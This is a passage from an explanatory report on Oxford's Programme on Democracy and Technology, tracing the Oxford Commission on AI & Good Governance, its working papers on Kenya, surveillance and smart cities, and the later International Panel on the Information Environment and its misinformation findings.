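The University of Oxford set up the commission in July 2020, at least six months before the group changed its name. The commission's task was to advise governments on buying and using AI, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New Commission to Address AI and Good Governance in Public Policy* (2020). Howard chaired it and Lisa-Maria Neudert was its secretary. The members included Safiya Noble, an American scholar of race and gender in digital media, and Weixing Shen, dean of the law school at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

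The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance formally belonged to the university and the Oxford Internet Institute, but it shared people and funders with the programme. Noble and another commissioner, the former British diplomat Julian King, also appear on the programme's project page at the institute. The commission's final report, *AI in the Public Service* (2021), thanks five foundations, all of which had also funded the programme. None of the programme's grant descriptions mentions the commission, so it is unclear whether the same grants paid for both.

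The commission published seven working papers on subjects well outside propaganda. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard analysed a poll of 154,195 people in 142 countries and found that 49% of people in Latin America and 43% in Europe thought AI would be harmful, compared with 11% in East Asia. Godofredo Ramizo interviewed senior officials in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore about "smart city" projects. He found that governments struggled to judge whether a project was viable and bargained from a weak position when a technology company had more money and influence than they did.

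In its final report, the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance argued that governments were buying AI systems they could not properly assess, while large companies set technical standards through their market share and legislation lagged behind. It proposed two international bodies in response. A scientific panel, modelled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, would review research on the effects of public-sector AI and identify points of consensus. A tribunal would use that evidence to settle disputes between governments, companies and civil society, for instance over intellectual property or the consequences of an agency's use of AI.

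The commissioners also wanted governments to train their staff and to disclose where they use AI. Officials would get practical toolkits to use until they were trained. An agency with members from several sectors would certify AI systems and keep checking them.

The tribunal is the most ambitious of these ideas and the hardest to imagine in practice. It would have authority only over those who opted in. Governments would have to waive sovereign immunity, and companies would have to give up appeals to other courts. In return, both would get fast, consistent rulings from judges with technical expertise. The commissioners cited the Court of Arbitration for Sport as an encouraging precedent, but sports federations can require athletes to accept that court in order to compete, and nobody has comparable power over a government or a large technology company.

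### Inequality

Of the commission's papers, the one on Kenya deals most directly with inequality. In *Old Cracks, New Tech*, Nyabola (2021) argued that an AI system carries the assumptions of its builders, who often know little about the politics of the country where it will be used. In a divided society, such a system can deepen existing divisions.

Her main example is a national identity database. In 2018 the Kenyan government set up a task force on AI and blockchain, the technology behind shared digital ledgers. The task force's 2019 report recommended using both in areas such as healthcare and food security, but by May 2021 the government had begun to carry out only one recommendation, the database. It planned to collect biometric data from every resident over the age of six and threatened to deny services to people who did not register. Kenya's existing identity system already discriminated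 against minorities. Members of minority groups sued because they feared the new one would do the same, and the government had to suspend the scheme and hurriedly pass a data protection law.

This is good evidence that a government can entrench discrimination through technology, but the database is not an AI system. Nyabola acknowledged that she mostly examined policy, because Kenya had no significant public uses of AI whose results she could measure. Her warning about AI therefore depends largely on comparison with the database and with the 2017 election, when the mobile networks needed for digital voting procedures were unavailable.

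She thought AI could improve people's access to services where it did not interfere with their rights, as in agriculture, but wanted room for human intervention in areas such as policing and the media. She was more doubtful about predictions of personal risk. One research team had used machine learning to identify people likely to contract HIV, and she objected that a category such as "young woman" reflects who is most at risk now, which has changed over time.

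Nyabola also raised a question of ownership. Kenyans had given medical data to university researchers for free, and some of those researchers later set up companies to profit from the results. She recommended a review of the AI already in use in Kenya, research on its political effects, stronger legislation, and training to help local politicians and researchers judge new proposals themselves.

The programme's website includes Nyabola's paper among its research, but the commission had hired her as an outside author. It is unclear whether the programme followed up with its own studies of algorithms and inequality.

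### Surveillance and censorship

The programme has a stronger record on surveillance, mainly because of one researcher, Yung Au. In *Surveillance as a Service* (2021), written while she was a doctoral student at the institute, Au showed that European companies selling AI-assisted surveillance systems to governments around the world also offer continual maintenance, updates and troubleshooting. This matters for regulation because a seller may remain involved long after an export has been approved.

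Au looked at three kinds of product: facial recognition, speech recognition, and systems that analyse people's behaviour and try to nudge it. In its summary of her paper, the commission warns that this market could do lasting harm if governments under-regulate it.

Au's thesis was also about the surveillance industry and activists who target its supply chain. The latest item on her page at the Programme on Democracy and Technology is dated March 2023. She later worked on an Oxford Internet Institute project about the patchwork of laws that govern the sale and use of AI for government surveillance. She has since become a visiting fellow in another department, where she is looking for ways to map the supply chain, according to *Dr Yung Au*, a page from the University of Oxford's School of Geography and the Environment. The research has continued, but more as part of one scholar's career than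 as a theme of the programme.

Censorship appears less in the programme's work. The Oxford Internet Institute studies it in its *Subversive Technologies Lab*, which covers internet shutdowns, surveillance and the tools activists use to resist them, but the lab mentions no connection with Howard's programme.

### Whom the programme set out to serve

The commission gave the programme some of the international reach it had promised Ford. Nyabola wrote from Nairobi, Ramizo interviewed Asian officials, and the commissioners came from China and Japan as well as Europe and the United States. The final report also appeared in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, French and Spanish, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Political and civic action needed to ensure good governance* (2021). But the programme had also promised Ford that it would collaborate with social justice organisations. It is unclear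 whether it formed any lasting partnerships with them, which would require more than hiring an author or interviewing officials.

The programme was already working with civil society before it changed its name. In December 2019 it launched an online guide called the ComProp Navigator, now the DemTech Navigator (Oxford Internet Institute, *Oxford experts launch new online tool to help fight disinformation*, 2019). The idea came from workshops that the group had held with civil society organisations in cities around the world. At the end of each workshop, participants listed useful resources, and the website was meant to share them more widely (Project on Computational Propaganda, *The ComProp Navigator*, 2019).

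Visitors to the Programme on Democracy and Technology's *The DemTech Navigator* choose the problems that worry them, and the site suggests material from the group and from people who work in civil society. The topics range from disinformation to doxxing (publishing someone's private details online to harm them). According to the programme's *The Team & Funders*, Au led the site's development with Cindy Ma, and the foundation Luminate paid for it. The Navigator shows that the group wanted to help campaigners as well as inform governments and journalists, but it is still a guide to online propaganda, the group's old subject.

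Egerton Neto's interview about misinformation and LGBTI+ people, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Pride month* (2023), points to a similar audience. According to his profile at the Programme on Democracy and Technology, he had come out as gay in one of Brazil's largest newspapers and become an advocate for diversity there. The interview suggests that the programme was thinking about who suffers most from misinformation, a question close to the theme of inequality. But it was an interview for Pride month, not research on the subject.

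### From a summit to a scientific panel

The IPIE grew out of a proposal at the 2021 Nobel Prize Summit, organised by the Nobel Foundation and the US National Academy of Sciences. Howard founded it with Sheldon Himelfarb, head of PeaceTech Lab, the programme's partner on the Ukraine newsletter. The IPIE says it spent 18 months preparing for its launch in May 2023, which would mean it began in late 2021, around the time Howard and his fellow commissioners called for a scientific panel on public-sector AI.

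In September 2022 a founding group of 30 experts met at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The following January, the leaders of the research panels and other experts met in Costa Rica to plan the next few months' work. When the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) launched publicly at the 2023 Nobel Prize Summit in Washington, it had over 200 scientists from 55 countries. Howard became its chair and Himelfarb ran its secretariat, according to the Oxford Martin School's *International Panel on the Information Environment launches at 2023 Nobel Prize Summit* (2023). Howard is now its president, according to the IPIE's *Philip Howard*.

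The IPIE closely resembles the body the commission proposed, but its subject is broader. IPIE (2023) described Noble, one of the commissioners, as an architect of the organisation. Like the climate panel, the IPIE brings researchers together to assess published evidence and look for consensus. But the climate panel's members are governments, which approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. The IPIE is a non-governmental organisation, so governments have made no similar commitment to its conclusions.

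The commissioners had already considered one objection to such a body, that a field of social research can become fixed on accepted ideas. They replied that researchers know enough about encouraging diversity and creativity to prevent this, but did not explain how. The concern is fair for a young field in which scholars still disagree about basic definitions.

By 2026 the IPIE had six panels, according to its *Announcements*. They cover standards for AI audits, AI and peacebuilding, AI and economic inclusion, climate science, child protection on social media, and ways of measuring the information environment. The panel on audits came first, according to the Wikipedia article *International Panel on the Information Environment*, and the IPIE announced several others at the UN Summit of the Future in September 2024. The Oxford commissioners had recommended that summit as a place to start international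 cooperation on AI.

### What the panel has found

The IPIE's first reports, in July 2023, were a systematic review of ways to counter misinformation and a statistical analysis of how platforms respond to it, drawing on 4,798 publications. The researchers found an emerging consensus that labelling misleading content and correcting it with accurate information help people evaluate it. The National Academies' *Nobel Prize Summit Fuels Initiatives to Combat Misinformation and Disinformation* (2023) reported the same result from the summit and quoted Howard, who called labels and corrections the two most promising changes social media companies could make.

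The finding is narrow, despite the number of publications. Helping someone evaluate a post is a modest effect, and it does not show that the person will change their mind about politics or vaccines. The IPIE also said that other measures might work, but there was little consensus about them. It asked researchers to use standard definitions, report their statistics more fully and study more places outside the West. The IPIE may therefore have left out some measures because too few researchers had tested them well. Its list did not include cutting off campaigners' income, which the programme's own study of anti-vaccination sites had recommended.

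The panel has also surveyed experts every year since 2023. The IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025) reports that 72% of the 438 researchers in the 2025 survey, who came from 76 countries, expected the information environment to get worse, 9 points more than in 2024 and 18 more than in 2023. In September 2026 the panel presented results from 470 experts in 71 countries. Three in four expected the information environment to worsen over the next year, the highest share so far, according to the Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026*.

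The latest rise is small and could reflect who answered. People who study misinformation may also be quicker than others to see it getting worse. Their reasons are more informative than the overall figure. In the IPIE's *Global Information Environment Faces Escalating Threats, Experts Warn* (2024), they named social media owners, politicians and governments as the biggest threats. Two years later, unaccountable platforms still worried them more than generative AI did, though concern about AI-generated video was growing.

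### Generative AI

The commission finished about a year before ChatGPT made generative AI widely available, so its papers are mostly about older systems that classify, predict or recognise. It is unclear how much the programme has published on generative AI since then. The IPIE has reported widespread use of generative AI in the 2024 national elections, which continues the programme's old interest in elections under another organisation's name.

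Other researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to study how conversational AI can change people's political opinions. Their question is very close to Howard's original one about bots, but the December 2025 announcement of the study does not link it to his programme.

### Did the wider agenda move to the IPIE?

There is a good case that the broader work moved to the IPIE, which went public in the year the programme's last listed grant ended. Several people from the programme and the commission now work with it. Its panel on AI and economic inclusion is closer to the promised work on inequality than anything the programme is known to have published after 2021. Some of the funding may have moved too. The IPIE has received a grant for AI research from the Omidyar Network, which the programme's list of funders names as the original source of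 what became the programme's largest philanthropic gift.

The programme collected tweets, coded websites and interviewed people, while the IPIE mostly weighs what others have published. For example, Esser, Solis and Chan (2026) compared ten existing indexes for the panel in *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments*. The panel's expert surveys also produce new data, and its worldwide count of AI incidents in elections resembles the programme's old inventories of cyber troops.

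The most likely explanation is that Howard took his broader interests to the IPIE, while much of the original research needed to pursue them stayed with individual scholars or was never done. Surveillance is the clearest example. None of the IPIE's six panels is devoted to it, and Au has continued her work elsewhere. The IPIE also depends on other people's studies, and the experts in its 2026 survey warned that problems with funding and data access were making the information environment harder to study.
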